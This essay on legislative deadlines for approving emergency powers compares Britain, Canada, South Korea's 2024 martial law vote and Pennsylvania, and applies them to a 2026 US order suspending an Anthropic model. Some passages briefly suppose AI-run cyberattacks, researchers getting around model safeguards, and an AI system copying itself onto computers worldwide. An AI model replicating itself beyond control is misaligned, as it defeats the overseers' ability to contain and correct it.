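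The Inquiry thought the Act might still be useful as a stopgap. It recommended a review of whether ministers could use Part 2 in the first weeks of an emergency, until Parliament passed a more specific law. The UK Government agreed to the review and must lay it before Parliament by March 2027. The Cabinet Office collected views until 4 October 2026 and asked, among other things, whether the three conditions were still appropriate.

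### The made-affirmative procedure in the pandemic

No minister has used the seven-day deadline, so the best British evidence on how approval deadlines work in practice comes from a weaker version, the made-affirmative procedure. Under this procedure, a minister signs regulations into law before Parliament sees them. The regulations usually take effect at once and lapse unless Parliament approves them within a fixed period. The length depends on the Act that gives the minister the power, according to the UK Parliament's *Made affirmative Delegated Legislation Committee (DLC) debate*.

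Under the 1984 Act, the approval period is 28 days, and the count pauses while Parliament is away for more than four days. A recess therefore gives the minister more time without a vote. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, members must instead return from a recess within five days.

Ministers had laid 582 regulations and similar legal instruments before the UK Parliament because of COVID-19 by 3 March 2022, according to the *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard, 2020-2022* (2020) from the Hansard Society, a research charity that studies Parliament.

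| Procedure | Instruments | If Parliament did nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made negative | 417 | The measure stayed in force |
| Made affirmative | 118 | The measure lapsed |
| Draft affirmative | 44 | The measure never took effect |
| Other | 3 | No approval deadline of this kind |

Only a fifth of the instruments (118) were made affirmative, meaning they were already law but needed a vote to stay in force. Of these, 100 used the urgent power in the 1984 Act. Almost three-quarters of the instruments were made negative, which is a termination rule because the measure stands unless one House votes to annul it within 40 days.

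An emergency measure can run for most of its term before the House of Lords debates it, as happened with the ban on evictions in England. On 19 February 2021 ministers laid regulations that kept the ban in place until 31 March. The Lords met the deadline by debating and approving them on 18 March, 27 days later, but the ban then had less than two weeks left. Four days after the vote, ministers laid new regulations extending it to 31 May.

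Sixty-six of the COVID-19 instruments took effect before ministers had presented ("laid") them to Parliament, though ministers then had to notify the Speakers of both Houses and explain the urgency. According to the Hansard Society's *Building on the 'Brady amendment'* (2020), ministers had laid 247 instruments by late September 2020, many of them during the summer recess, and MPs were frustrated that they could not debate and vote on the instruments before they came into force.

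The Hansard Society doesn't give a total for how many regulations ministers replaced before Parliament voted on them, but its examples show how easily this could happen. In September 2020 ministers changed the area covered by restrictions in Blackburn and Bradford twice in 12 hours. That autumn they moved England from local restrictions to a three-tier system, then to a national lockdown and then to a new set of tiers, revoking the previous regulations each time. In September 2021 they replaced insolvency regulations that Parliament had not yet approved and that had not yet come into force.

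Replacing regulations weakens an approval deadline because each new instrument has its own 28-day deadline. A minister who revokes regulations on day 20 and issues similar ones never needs a vote on the first set. During the pandemic, ministers usually had an honest reason to replace regulations, since the virus kept changing and they often had to correct drafting mistakes. An AI emergency could also give them an honest reason. If a developer patched its model in the second week of a shutdown, officials would probably want to issue a revised order, which would restart the deadline.

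The dashboard also gives no total for instruments that Parliament rejected. It describes only one lapse, of an instrument that ministers made in late 2021 to amend the self-isolation rules. That instrument ceased to have effect because nobody scheduled the approval votes "due to a clerical oversight", not because of opposition to the measure. Ministers had to make a replacement in January 2022.

The mistake confirms that regulations lapse when Parliament does not approve them in time. A British government therefore loses its own regulations if it prevents an approval vote, whereas leaders of the US House could protect the Canada tariffs by preventing a vote. The lapse barely hindered ministers, though, because the law let them make the same rule again.

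Several parliamentary bodies were unhappy with how the procedure had worked. In June 2022, a member of the Lords Constitution Committee told peers that the procedures in the two main Acts had contributed to "significantly restricted" scrutiny (Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 and the Use and Scrutiny of Emergency Powers (Constitution Committee Report)* (2022)). The committee argued in its report, on the UK Parliament website, that emergency powers "are lent, not granted" and that governments should return them as swiftly and completely as possible. The made-affirmative procedure is much less common in normal times. For one recent session, the Hansard Society's *Statutory Instruments Dashboard* lists seven such instruments, compared with 270 made negative instruments.

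### Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada's federal cabinet can declare four kinds of national emergency, two of which could matter for AI. A public welfare emergency covers disasters and accidents that endanger life or property or disrupt essential supplies. It ends after 90 days unless the cabinet revokes or extends it, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Emergencies Act* (2022). A public order emergency arises from "threats to the security of Canada" and lasts 30 days. The cabinet can declare either kind only if no other Canadian law can deal with the situation effectively.

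In Canada, a declaration of emergency takes effect at once. Section 58 of the *Emergencies Act* (Department of Justice Canada) requires a minister to put a motion to confirm it before each House within seven sitting days, along with the reasons for the declaration and a report on consultation with the provinces. Debate begins on the next sitting day and continues without interruption until the House is ready to vote. If either House votes against the motion, the declaration ends that day.

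The minister has seven days to present the motion, counting only days on which the House sits. The Act sets no deadline for members to finish debating and vote, so if a House keeps debating, the declaration stays in force until its 30 or 90 days run out. The Canadian government must therefore ask for approval, but the emergency does not end just because Parliament has not voted, whereas under the British Act it would.

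Under section 59, twenty members of the House of Commons or ten senators can also file a motion to revoke the declaration without waiting for the government. Their House must take it up within three sitting days, debate it for no more than ten hours, and then vote. If that House passes the motion, the emergency ends on the date it specifies, which "may not be earlier than the day of the vote", according to the Department of Justice Canada's text. *Chadha* rules out this kind of one-chamber veto in the United States.

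The cabinet must separately table each order it makes under the declaration within two sitting days. If an order needs to stay secret, the cabinet instead sends it to a committee of members from both Houses who have sworn an oath of secrecy. The same small groups of members can force a vote on revoking or amending a single order, but here both Houses must agree. Opponents of an AI shutdown could therefore challenge the order without denying that there was an emergency. The secrecy rule would also let at least some legislators read an order that contained details of a working cyber weapon.

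The table sets the three approval procedures side by side.

| | Civil Contingencies Act | Made affirmative under the 1984 Act | Emergencies Act, public order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time limit | Both Houses approve within 7 days of laying | Both Houses approve within 28 days | Government presents its motion within 7 sitting days |
| During a recess | Parliament must return within 5 days | The count pauses | Parliament must return within 7 days |
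| If nobody votes | Lapses after 7 days | Lapses after 28 days | Continues to day 30 |
| If one House votes no | Lapses when the 7 days end | Does not survive the deadline | Ends that day |

### Ottawa, February 2022

Canada first used the Act against the Freedom Convoy, in which truck drivers and others protesting pandemic restrictions had blocked the centre of Ottawa for more than two weeks. Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency on 14 February 2022. The declaration would expire after 30 days unless ended or extended sooner (Courthouse Libraries BC (2022)).

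On Wednesday 16 February, a minister tabled the motion to confirm, the reasons and the report on consultation, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He asked for the debate to start at the next sitting. The Act allowed seven sitting days for tabling these documents, and the government took two days. Members could read its case against the protesters before they had to vote.

Debate began on Thursday 17 February but stopped overnight. Early on Friday, the parliamentary police told members to stay away while officers cleared protesters from the surrounding streets, and the day's sitting was cancelled. CPC(M-L), the website of a small communist party that opposed the declaration, reported that debate resumed at 7 a.m. on Saturday. According to the Alberta Civil Liberties Research Centre (2022), the House debated for three full days, from 19 to 21 February. The House confirmed the declaration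 on the evening of 21 February, a week after the government had issued it.

The police operation kept the House from sitting for only one day, but an AI emergency might disrupt a legislature's timetable more. A cyberattack that disabled communications or transport could stop members from meeting at all. A Canadian declaration would stay in force while they were unable to meet, whereas the British regulations would lapse.

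The Senate began its debate on Tuesday 22 February. A vote seemed possible that evening, but several senators challenged the government's case and the debate continued, according to the encyclopedia entry *Emergencies Act*. Opponents had also filed a motion under section 59 to revoke the declaration. The government revoked the declaration on Wednesday 23 February, and the Senate never voted on it.

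Revoking the declaration also ended every order made under it, as the Attorney General of Canada explained in a court filing that April, *AGC* (2022). The Act still required a parliamentary committee to review how the government had used its powers, and gave the cabinet 60 days to set up an inquiry into why it had declared the emergency.

The declaration had about three weeks left when the government acted. The simplest explanation seems to be that the police had already cleared the streets, so the government had much less need for the powers. But it may also have feared losing in the Senate, where a single defeat would have ended the declaration immediately, whatever the Commons had decided. As with George W. Bush's Hurricane Katrina proclamation, we cannot tell the reason from the timing alone.

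### Do governing majorities approve everything?

One objection to these deadlines is that the government will win the vote. In a parliamentary system, the prime minister normally holds office with the support of most members of the lower house. Those members would embarrass their own leaders during an emergency if they voted down the measure, so most will not do it.

The British record largely supports the objection. Parliament voted repeatedly on COVID-19 measures, and the only made-affirmative lapse that the Hansard Society describes was an accident. Members often had little choice. Politics.co.uk reported in *MPs say parliament was not given enough of a say on Covid* that a Commons committee called the six-monthly votes to renew the Coronavirus Act "take it or leave it", because MPs could not reject one power without voting down the whole Act. A power to amend, like the one Parliament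 has over regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, would have helped give them more choice.

Canada in 2022 is a stronger test, because Trudeau's Liberals lacked a majority in the Commons and needed another party's votes, which the New Democrats supplied. The House confirmed the emergency even though police had already removed the main protest, and two days later the government decided it no longer needed the powers.

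Defenders of approval deadlines can accept all of this and still argue that the vote is worth holding, because a government that needs approval has to explain itself in public. The Canadian case supports them. Members had written reasons on the third day of the emergency, and the inquiry and the review committee could later check those reasons against the evidence. In June 2026, by contrast, members of Congress had to write to ask for the legal basis of the Anthropic order. If the Canadian rules had applied and Congress had sat every weekday, the government would have had to give it the order by 16 June and the written reasons by 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the order.

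But the deadline for a vote did not produce those reasons by itself. Canada's Act separately requires the minister to file them. Scotland used the made-affirmative procedure heavily during the pandemic, and a committee of the Scottish Parliament still had to ask ministers for written statements explaining why each instrument was urgent. The committee wanted "a consistent level of detailed justification and evidence" before an instrument came into force, and complained that members had no obvious way to debate whether the urgency was real. A legislature that mainly wants reasons could require them without an approval vote, and would get them sooner by setting a deadline for the reasons than for the vote.

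The vote matters most when the government's support is uncertain. A few uneasy members of the governing party can win a concession from a government that might otherwise lose the vote, and an upper house that the government does not control can reject the measure. Both depend on the vote being held while the measure is still in force. If Lutnick's order had been a British emergency regulation, laid on Monday 15 June, it would have needed approval by the end of 21 June. Under the 28-day rule, ministers would have had until about 9 July, and the order would have ended on 30 June without any vote.

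The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that ministers should normally get Parliament's approval before substantial public health powers take effect. Where they could not wait, the regulations should typically expire within two months, and ministers should report on their use of emergency powers every two months. In its response, the UK Government called expiry dates and reporting duties "useful mechanisms" but left the choice of procedure to the government in office during the next emergency. A two-month limit might suit a pandemic, but the Anthropic order lasted less than a third of that time.

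## South Korea's vote to lift martial law in December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. At 1:02 a.m., two hours and 35 minutes later, South Korea's National Assembly voted 190 to 0 to demand that he lift it, with soldiers already inside the building. By comparison, Canada's House of Commons took a week to vote on the convoy emergency, and the US Congress has never passed a resolution ending an emergency in fewer than 17 days. A legislature can reverse an emergency measure overnight, but most of what made this vote so fast would be missing if a government sent a confidential order to one AI company.

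### Article 77

Article 77 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*, as translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, lets the President proclaim martial law in war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency. The stronger form of martial law allows special measures on arrest warrants, free speech, the press and public assembly. The President must notify the National Assembly "without delay". If a majority of all its members asks him to lift martial law, he "shall comply".

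Article 77 requires a majority of all members to lift martial law, which means 151 of 300, however many attend. Most Assembly decisions need only a majority of those present, so 76 votes can be enough if 151 members attend. Under Article 77, an absent member helps the President as much as one who votes to keep martial law, which gave Yoon a strong reason to keep members out of the building.

The procedure is otherwise short. The Assembly has one chamber, and the President can veto bills but not a request under Article 77. If the Assembly had needed to pass a law, Yoon could have sent it back within 15 days, much as an American president can veto a joint resolution. The Assembly would then have needed two-thirds of the members present to override him. With all 300 there, that would have been 200 votes, ten more than it got that night.

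Article 76 of the same constitution lets the President issue urgent economic orders when there is no time to wait for the Assembly to meet, but they lose effect "forthwith" if the Assembly doesn't approve them. Martial law, by contrast, continues until the Assembly votes to lift it, so a President who can stop the Assembly from meeting can keep martial law in force.

### The night of 3 December

| Time | Event | Since the declaration |
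| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law | – |
| 11:04 p.m. | Police have blocked every entrance to the Assembly | 37 min |
| 11:25 p.m. | The martial law commander bans all political activity, including the Assembly's | 58 min |
| 11:57 p.m. | Special forces reach the main building | 1 h 30 min |
| 12:36 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and get inside | 2 h 9 min |
| 12:48 a.m. | The Assembly opens its session | 2 h 21 min |
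| 1:02 a.m. | Members vote 190 to 0 | 2 h 35 min |
| 1:11 a.m. | Troops begin to withdraw | 2 h 44 min |
| 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet formally lifts martial law | 6 h 3 min |

The opposition controlled the Assembly and had been impeaching Yoon's officials and cutting his budget. Yoon accused it of "anti-state activities". He was supposed to discuss the declaration with his cabinet first, but this check within the executive failed before the Assembly could act. He called in only some ministers and started the meeting once he had a quorum. An appeals court later found that he had violated nine ministers' right to take part, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*.

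Yoon never notified the Assembly either, but members had seen the broadcast. Lee Jae Myung, then the opposition leader and now the President, started a livestream on his way to the building and urged citizens to gather there. He climbed over the fence to get in, as did the Speaker, Woo Won-shik. The Constitutional Court found in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* that other members could not get in.

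Yoon believed that too few members had arrived for a vote, and told Kwak Jong-geun, the head of the special forces, to "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people". Kwak later said he had judged the order illegal and told his troops to stay out of the chamber. Assembly staff had blocked the entrances with furniture and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. The members inside voted 14 minutes after the session opened. The Library of Congress (2024) reported that 190 of the 300 members were present and all voted to lift martial law.

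### Why the Assembly could vote so quickly

The members voted within hours. They didn't need an investigation, because the motion was only to end martial law and anyone in Seoul could see that there was no war or armed uprising. The Constitutional Court took 111 days to reach much the same conclusion in Yoon's impeachment case, but it also had to be fair to Yoon and settle several other charges. Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, describes a trial with 16 witnesses and a 114-page decision.

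The opposition also had enough votes to pass the motion on its own. The Democratic Party alone held 170 seats, according to Asia News Network's *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo* (2025). Opposition members cast 172 of the 190 votes, 21 more than the motion needed. The other 18 came from Yoon's own People Power Party, whose leader had condemned the declaration while its floor leader called members to party headquarters instead of the Assembly. Those 18 votes made it harder to dismiss the result as partisan.

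Members also had an unusually strong motive to come, because the decree banned the Assembly's work. Yoon declared martial law on a Tuesday during the regular session, while the next year's budget was still under review, so many members were probably in or near Seoul. Assembling the 151 votes by 1 a.m. would have been much harder during a recess.

The Assembly's constitutional power to end martial law would not have been enough if the soldiers had moved faster. The army's Capital Defense Command repeatedly refused to let their helicopters cross restricted airspace because nobody would explain the purpose of the flights. The first request came at 10:48 p.m., and permission came at 11:31. Without that 43-minute delay, had everything else gone the same way, soldiers would have broken into the building at about 11:53 p.m., nearly an hour before the session opened. The Constitutional Court credited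 the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties only passively.

### After the vote

Speaker Woo announced that martial law was void. In practice, the President still had to finalise the lifting through a cabinet meeting, as The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Approves 'Martial Law Lift Proposal'* reported that night. Yoon took about three hours and 20 minutes to do so, longer than the Assembly had needed to meet and vote. The constitution sets no deadline for complying with the Assembly's vote and no penalty for refusing, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Parties push reform as PPP resists amendment* (2026). The article also says court testimony suggested Yoon had talked of declaring martial law again if necessary. The Assembly kept its session open until 5:54 a.m., which would have let members vote again quickly if he had.

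The penalties came later and under other laws. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, rejecting his argument that such a short period of martial law had done no harm. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection and called sending the military to the Assembly "the core of this case", according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026). Such a sentence may deter future presidents, but if Yoon had refused to comply with the Assembly's vote that night, it would have had no quick way to make him.

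On 3 July 2025 the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to deal with the blockade. The new rules forbid anyone to obstruct members trying to enter the Assembly and keep soldiers and police out unless the Speaker approves, according to BBC's *South Korea revises martial law rules after political crisis*. Representative Kwon Hyangyeop had introduced the amendment on 19 December 2024, as The Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Hyangyeop* reported, so it took more than six months to pass.

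The amendment probably wouldn't stop a president who was ready to break the law, since the Constitutional Court held that Yoon's blockade had already violated the constitution. But it may help the people who receive the orders, because a police officer at the gate can now point to a specific rule, while Kwak had to rely on his own judgement that dragging members out was illegal.

Six parties then tried to amend the constitution so that martial law would end immediately if the Assembly voted against it or failed to approve it within 48 hours. Under that rule, the 1:02 a.m. vote would have ended martial law without any action by the cabinet. A blockade that kept members from voting would have caused martial law to lapse after two days instead of keeping it in force.

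The amendment needed 191 votes in the Assembly, which then had 286 members. The People Power Party boycotted the vote on 7 May 2026, and Woo dropped the bill the next day after the party began a filibuster (The Straits Times, *South Korea Parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*). In November, a new Speaker, Cho Jeong-sik, promised that the Assembly would lead a constitutional revision (Park, 2026, *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says*). On the second anniversary of the declaration, President Lee promised safeguards against another insurrection, including constitutional revision (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv*).

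### The same vote on an order against an AI company

South Korea's Assembly could not use Article 77 to reverse an order suspending an AI model, because the article covers only martial law. If a minister issued the order under a statute that did not let the Assembly reverse it, the Assembly would have to pass a new law, which the President could veto. A country could copy Article 77 into an AI statute, although *Chadha* would rule this out in the United States. The table compares the conditions in Seoul with those in Washington when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic.

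| Condition for a vote within hours | Seoul, 3 December 2024 | Washington, 12 June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members know about the measure | Yoon announced it on television | Lutnick sent a private letter |
| Members can judge it without an inquiry | There was visibly no war | The danger depended on a disputed technical test |
| Opponents have a majority | The opposition held one | The President's party led both chambers |
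| Members feel an immediate need to act | The decree banned their work | Anthropic's users lost two products |
| Members are close by | A Tuesday during the regular session | A Friday evening |
| The executive must obey the vote | Yes, but with no deadline | No, Congress would have needed a law |
| Nobody stops the vote by force | Soldiers held back | No soldiers were involved |

Only the last condition clearly held in Washington. The lack of publicity would be the easiest problem to fix. Members of Congress learned about the order mainly because Anthropic chose to talk about it, and another company might stay silent to protect its negotiations or because the order forbade it to speak. A duty to notify the legislature would help, but Yoon ignored that duty. If a minister sent an order by private letter and did the same, the legislature might not find out for weeks. An AI law could make an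 order binding only once the legislature had received a copy, so an official who skipped the notice could not enforce the order.

Legislators would find it much harder to decide overnight whether to lift an emergency order on AI. The motion could be as short as the one in Seoul, but four days after the Anthropic order, Senator Mike Rounds still couldn't get a briefing on the reasons for it. Members who voted on the first night would have had to trust either the company or the government. They could more easily have judged whether the government had given them any evidence. A legislature could reasonably end an order solely because it had received none, though this would sometimes release a dangerous model because an official was slow to send the evidence.

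A hostile majority is partly luck, since voters had given Yoon's opponents a majority eight months earlier. AI may divide parties less neatly than martial law or tariffs do. The House members who questioned Lutnick's order came from both parties, but they only wrote him a letter. Nobody had threatened their own positions, and an order that mainly hurts one company and its customers is unlikely to get 151 legislators to turn up for a midnight vote.

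Even a binding vote might not restore Fable 5 at once. Lutnick had threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties, so if he had disputed whether a vote was valid, the company's lawyers would probably have told it to wait for him or a court. The failed Korean amendment suggests a partial solution, a statute under which the vote itself ends the order. Lawyers could still argue about whether the vote was valid, but the company would not have to wait for a minister to act. Anthropic restored the model the day after Lutnick lifted his controls, so the technical work needn't take long.

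## Automatic expiry in US states and in proposals for Congress

In May 2021, Pennsylvania voters limited their governor's disaster emergencies to 21 days unless both chambers of the state legislature, the General Assembly, vote to extend them. Previously, the governor could renew an emergency every 90 days unless his opponents found the votes to stop him. The change shifted the burden of finding votes to his supporters. Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat facing a Republican legislature, governed under both rules, so the two can be compared.

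### A resolution the governor could ignore

Pennsylvania Governor Wolf declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 6 March 2020 and renewed it on 3 June. The state's emergency statute let the General Assembly end an emergency "at any time" by concurrent resolution, after which the governor "shall" proclaim it over. Both chambers passed such a resolution on 9 June. Wolf did not comply, Republican senators sued him, and on 1 July the state supreme court ruled 5–2 in his favor. The five justices who sided with him were Democrats and the two dissenters were Republicans, according to PA Post's *Pa. Supreme Court sides with governor in dispute over emergency powers* (2020).

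In *Wolf v. Scarnati*, the court had to decide whether the resolution needed Wolf's signature. Pennsylvania's constitution has a presentment clause almost identical to the federal one, and the court had adopted *Chadha*'s reasoning in 1987. The senators argued that the emergency proclamation only declared a fact, so ending it changed no law. Wecht (2020) replied for the majority that the proclamation had moved public money, suspended regulations and mobilised the National Guard. He imagined an agency that orders every business to buy a fire extinguisher, and a legislature that cancels the order by resolution. The resolution would not require the executive to do anything, he reasoned, but it would change what businesses must do, so it would still be lawmaking. Wecht wrote that a legislative veto over emergency powers might be a good idea, but "it is not a constitutional idea under our current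 Charter".

In his dissent in *Wolf v. Scarnati*, Chief Justice Saylor (2020) argued that emergency powers were so broad that they justified an equally extraordinary check. His argument has some force, since the legislature had granted the power and the check in the same paragraph of the statute. After the ruling, the governor kept the power, but the legislature could use the check only with his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

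### The 2021 amendments

Constitutional amendments in Pennsylvania must pass the legislature twice and then win a popular vote, but they do not go to the governor. Republicans put two on the ballot for 18 May 2021. One changed the Pennsylvania Constitution's *Action on concurrent orders and resolutions* clause so that votes to end or extend a disaster emergency no longer need the governor's approval. The other added the 21-day limit. Under the ballot question's wording, an emergency would expire "regardless of the severity of the emergency", according to Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania Emergency Declarations Amendment (2021)*. This wording was accurate but hardly neutral. Spotlight PA (2021) reported that just under 52% of voters supported curtailing the governor's powers.

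The legislature used its new power three weeks later, taking two days to end the COVID emergency. The House acted on Tuesday 8 June, and a Senate committee voted at about 10 p.m. on Wednesday. The full Senate voted 30–20 to end the emergency on Thursday morning, and the House had accepted the Senate's changes by lunchtime, according to the Pennsylvania Senate's *Legislative Journal* (2021).

By then Wolf had lifted every COVID restriction except the mask mandate. The emergency now served mainly to support waivers of state regulations and some federal aid. Senator Schwank, a Democrat, warned that the vote could cost poor families $47 million a month in extra food aid. Kim Ward, the Republican majority leader, thought the state could keep the money but was not certain. Senators voted 50–0 for a separate bill to keep the waivers in place until the end of September.

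An AI emergency could have the same problem if one declaration supported both a shutdown order and money to repair hacked hospitals. Pennsylvania's amendment partly deals with this by letting the legislature extend a declaration "in whole or part".

Kentucky adopted a similar limit by statute, without amending its constitution. The statute limited many of the governor's emergency orders to 30 days, and the governor challenged it. In *Cameron v. Beshear* (2021), the state's supreme court sided with the legislature, largely because the governor's emergency powers came from statute. A legislature that can grant a power can usually grant it for a limited time, which makes automatic expiry easier to defend in court than a legislative veto.

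### What Pennsylvania has renewed

Wolf had declared an emergency over opioid deaths in January 2018 and renewed it 15 times, most recently on 4 August 2021, according to Berks Weekly (2021). Under the new rule, that last renewal lasted only 21 days. WHYY's *Wolf wants lawmakers to extend opioid emergency declaration* reported that Wolf asked lawmakers to consider returning to Harrisburg, the state capital, to extend it. They declined, and the emergency ended on 25 August. For the previous three and a half years, opponents would have needed to pass a resolution to end it.

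Pennsylvania's legislature has been willing to renew emergency declarations that nobody opposes. In September 2021, it voted unanimously to extend the declaration for Hurricane Ida, which had killed at least four people in the state, on the day it would have expired. Governor Wolf had asked for an extension until 29 November, but the legislature gave him until 27 October (Caruso, 2021, *PA General Assembly Votes To Extend Governor's Hurricane Ida Disaster Declaration*). Senator Katie Muth, a Democrat, complained that disaster relief was now "at the mercy, unfortunately, of the political process".

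In June 2023 a burning tanker truck brought down part of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Governor Josh Shapiro declared an emergency on 12 June, which would expire on 3 July unless the legislature extended it. The House voted on 26 June to extend it for a year, but the Senate never took up that resolution. On 28 June it passed its own, which extended the emergency only to 1 November. The House then had to suspend its rules, which takes a two-thirds majority, to vote before members left for the weekend. Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Neilson rallies successful effort to keep I-95 work on schedule* describes Representative Ed Neilson telephoning "everybody" so that the extension would not get lost in budget talks. The extension passed unanimously on day 18 of the emergency.

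The chambers had passed different texts, as the US House and Senate did on the Canada tariffs. The disagreement in Congress kept the tariffs in force under a termination rule, but under Pennsylvania's expiry rule a similar disagreement nearly stopped work on a motorway that every legislator wanted to rebuild. The risk returns with each extension, and this emergency needed several. The latest ran to 29 May 2024, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *I-95 disaster emergency proclamation extended until May*.

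### The ARTICLE ONE Act

Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, want a similar rule for Congress. They introduced the ARTICLE ONE Act on 20 August 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Chip Roy's *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026). The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved an earlier version in September 2024, according to the Office of Rep. Steve Cohen's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), but that version did not become law. If Congress does not pass the new bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

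Under the June 2026 draft, if Congress approved an emergency within the first 30 days, it would last until one year after the President sent Congress the declaration. Each further year would need both an executive order and another joint resolution.

The President would also have to list the statutory powers he meant to use, and Congress could approve some and refuse others. The bill allows only amendments that add a power to the list or remove one. A majority could therefore accept that an AI-run cyberattack was an emergency and still refuse the power to close data centres. But it could not approve one order and refuse another made under the same power.

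Any member could introduce an approval resolution, which would leave the committee automatically after ten days. In the House, a member could then call for a vote from the third legislative day, with two hours of debate. In the Senate, the bill's time limits would remove the usual need for 60 votes. If a member introduced the resolution on the first day and the House committee used all its time, the House could vote in about two weeks, leaving about two more weeks for the Senate and the President.

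The bill keeps each chamber's right to change its own rules, which House leaders used to block votes on the tariffs. That right would help them less under the bill, because a President who wanted to keep his emergency would need the vote to happen.

An emergency could also lapse because Congress was in recess. The bill lets the Speaker and the Senate majority leader recall members only if both minority leaders agree, so one minority leader could block a recall until the 30 days ran out. The exception for a Congress that is physically unable to meet would not apply if members were simply at home. If the emergency lapsed, the government would have to end any contracts it had signed under the emergency powers, perhaps including one with a firm repairing the damage from an AI attack.

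The bill has a large exemption for emergencies in which the President uses only IEEPA, the statute behind the tariffs on Canada. Those emergencies would stay under the present rules, so opponents of the tariffs would still have needed to overcome a veto. If the President added a power from any other statute, the whole emergency would need approval, so a President who wanted to restrict dealings with an AI company would have a reason to use IEEPA alone. The bill also would not have covered Lutnick's order against Anthropic, because that order did not depend on a declared emergency.

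Supporters mainly cite emergencies that never end. Roy points to the COVID-19 pandemic, and Cohen to an emergency from the Carter administration. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said of an earlier version that Congress can do little under current law to stop a president from exploiting these powers, and the record of termination resolutions supports her view.

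The case against the bill is that one chamber could let a necessary emergency lapse. A hostile House majority could withhold approval to win an unrelated fight over spending, and even a friendly one could run out of time. Pennsylvania's motorway emergency nearly lapsed for lack of time, although nobody opposed it. Thirty days with a guaranteed vote should usually be enough to approve an emergency after an obvious disaster. The risk is greater in a technical dispute, where members may reasonably hesitate to approve a power when they cannot check the justification for it.

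### Rising majorities

Both Pennsylvania's rule and Roy's bill let a loyal majority renew an emergency indefinitely. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed to prevent this by requiring a larger majority for each renewal. In a chamber of 100 members, for example, the first vote might require a simple majority, and the next three 60, 70 and 80 votes. An emergency with 55 supporters would survive the first vote and fail the second. To continue it, the government would have to persuade opposition members, who have no partisan reason to believe it.

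The higher thresholds also let a small group end an emergency. When 80 votes are required, 21 members could end one that the other 79 considered real, or demand an unrelated concession for their support. The threshold also rises with time whether or not the danger has fallen. If an AI system had copied itself onto computers around the world and officials were still finding copies after six months, the government would need its largest majority just as the public was getting tired of the emergency.

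Defenders of Ackerman's scheme can reply that a legislature facing a danger that lasts for months should pass an ordinary law. That is a good answer when the legislature can agree on one, and it suits AI reasonably well, since permanent safety rules would be better than a series of emergency orders. But the scheme would probably have to go into a constitution, because if Congress adopted it by statute, a later Congress could repeal the higher thresholds with an ordinary bill. The scheme would also do very little about short emergencies, since the higher thresholds apply only when an order is renewed.

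### Letting one order end and issuing another

British ministers could restart an approval deadline by replacing their regulations, and the same tactic would work against a short limit on AI orders. If each order can last seven days without approval, a minister who wants 18 days can issue three orders in a row.

The *Disaster emergency declaration and management* (2021) section of the Pennsylvania Constitution bars the governor from following an expired declaration with another based on "the same or substantially similar facts and circumstances" unless the legislature approves. Roy's bill has a similar bar that applies after 30 days without approval.

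Both rules may let an executive avoid the bar on a second declaration by ending the first one early. Suppose a President declares an emergency, sees that Congress will not approve it, and ends it on day 29. He then declares another the same day over the same circumstances. Because the first 30 days have not run out, he could argue that the bar does not apply and that he has until day 59. He could not do this again, because the first period would by then have expired without approval. A court might reject his argument as an obvious evasion, but it would have to rule quickly for the decision to matter. A governor of Pennsylvania who revoked a declaration on day 20 could similarly argue that it had never "expired", though the legislature could end the new one by a simple majority. Lawmakers could close the gap by barring a second declaration however the first one ended.

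Defining the "same circumstances" would be harder with AI. If a company repairs a flaw in its model and a researcher finds another way around the safeguards a week later, officials could argue, perhaps correctly, that the circumstances are new. A stricter law could cap the total days the government may restrict one model, or a close successor, without the legislature's approval. The cap would apply even to a real new danger, so officials who had used up their days on a weak case would need the legislature's approval before acting on a strong one.

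A bar of this kind does not stop the executive from using a different law, as Wolf's administration did after the COVID emergency ended. On 31 August 2021 the acting health secretary, Alison Beam, used disease-control law to order masks in schools from 7 September. On 10 November a state court ruled four to one that she lacked the authority, but an appeal put the decision on hold within hours, according to WITF's *Pennsylvania court throws out governor's school mask mandate* (2021).

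The state supreme court ended the mandate on 10 December. The justices reasoned that the legislature's vote in June had also removed any legal justification for the mandate, according to the Associated Press' *Lack of emergency order or regulation doomed Pennsylvania mask mandate* (2021). So the vote limited what the administration could do under other laws, but the mandate had been in force for 94 days before the litigation ended. An AI order that lasted a few weeks would be over long before a case like this was decided.

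### Seven, 21 or 30 days

The table applies three limits to an order that begins on 12 June 2026 and the government wants to keep in force for 18 days, the duration of Lutnick's order. In each case, the assumption is that the legislature does not approve an extension.

| Limit | Date of lapse | Lasts the full 18 days? | Orders needed if the government may reissue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 19 June | No, it ends 11 days early | 3 |
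| 21 days | 3 July | Yes, with 3 days to spare | 1 |
| 30 days | 12 July | Yes, with 12 days to spare | 1 |

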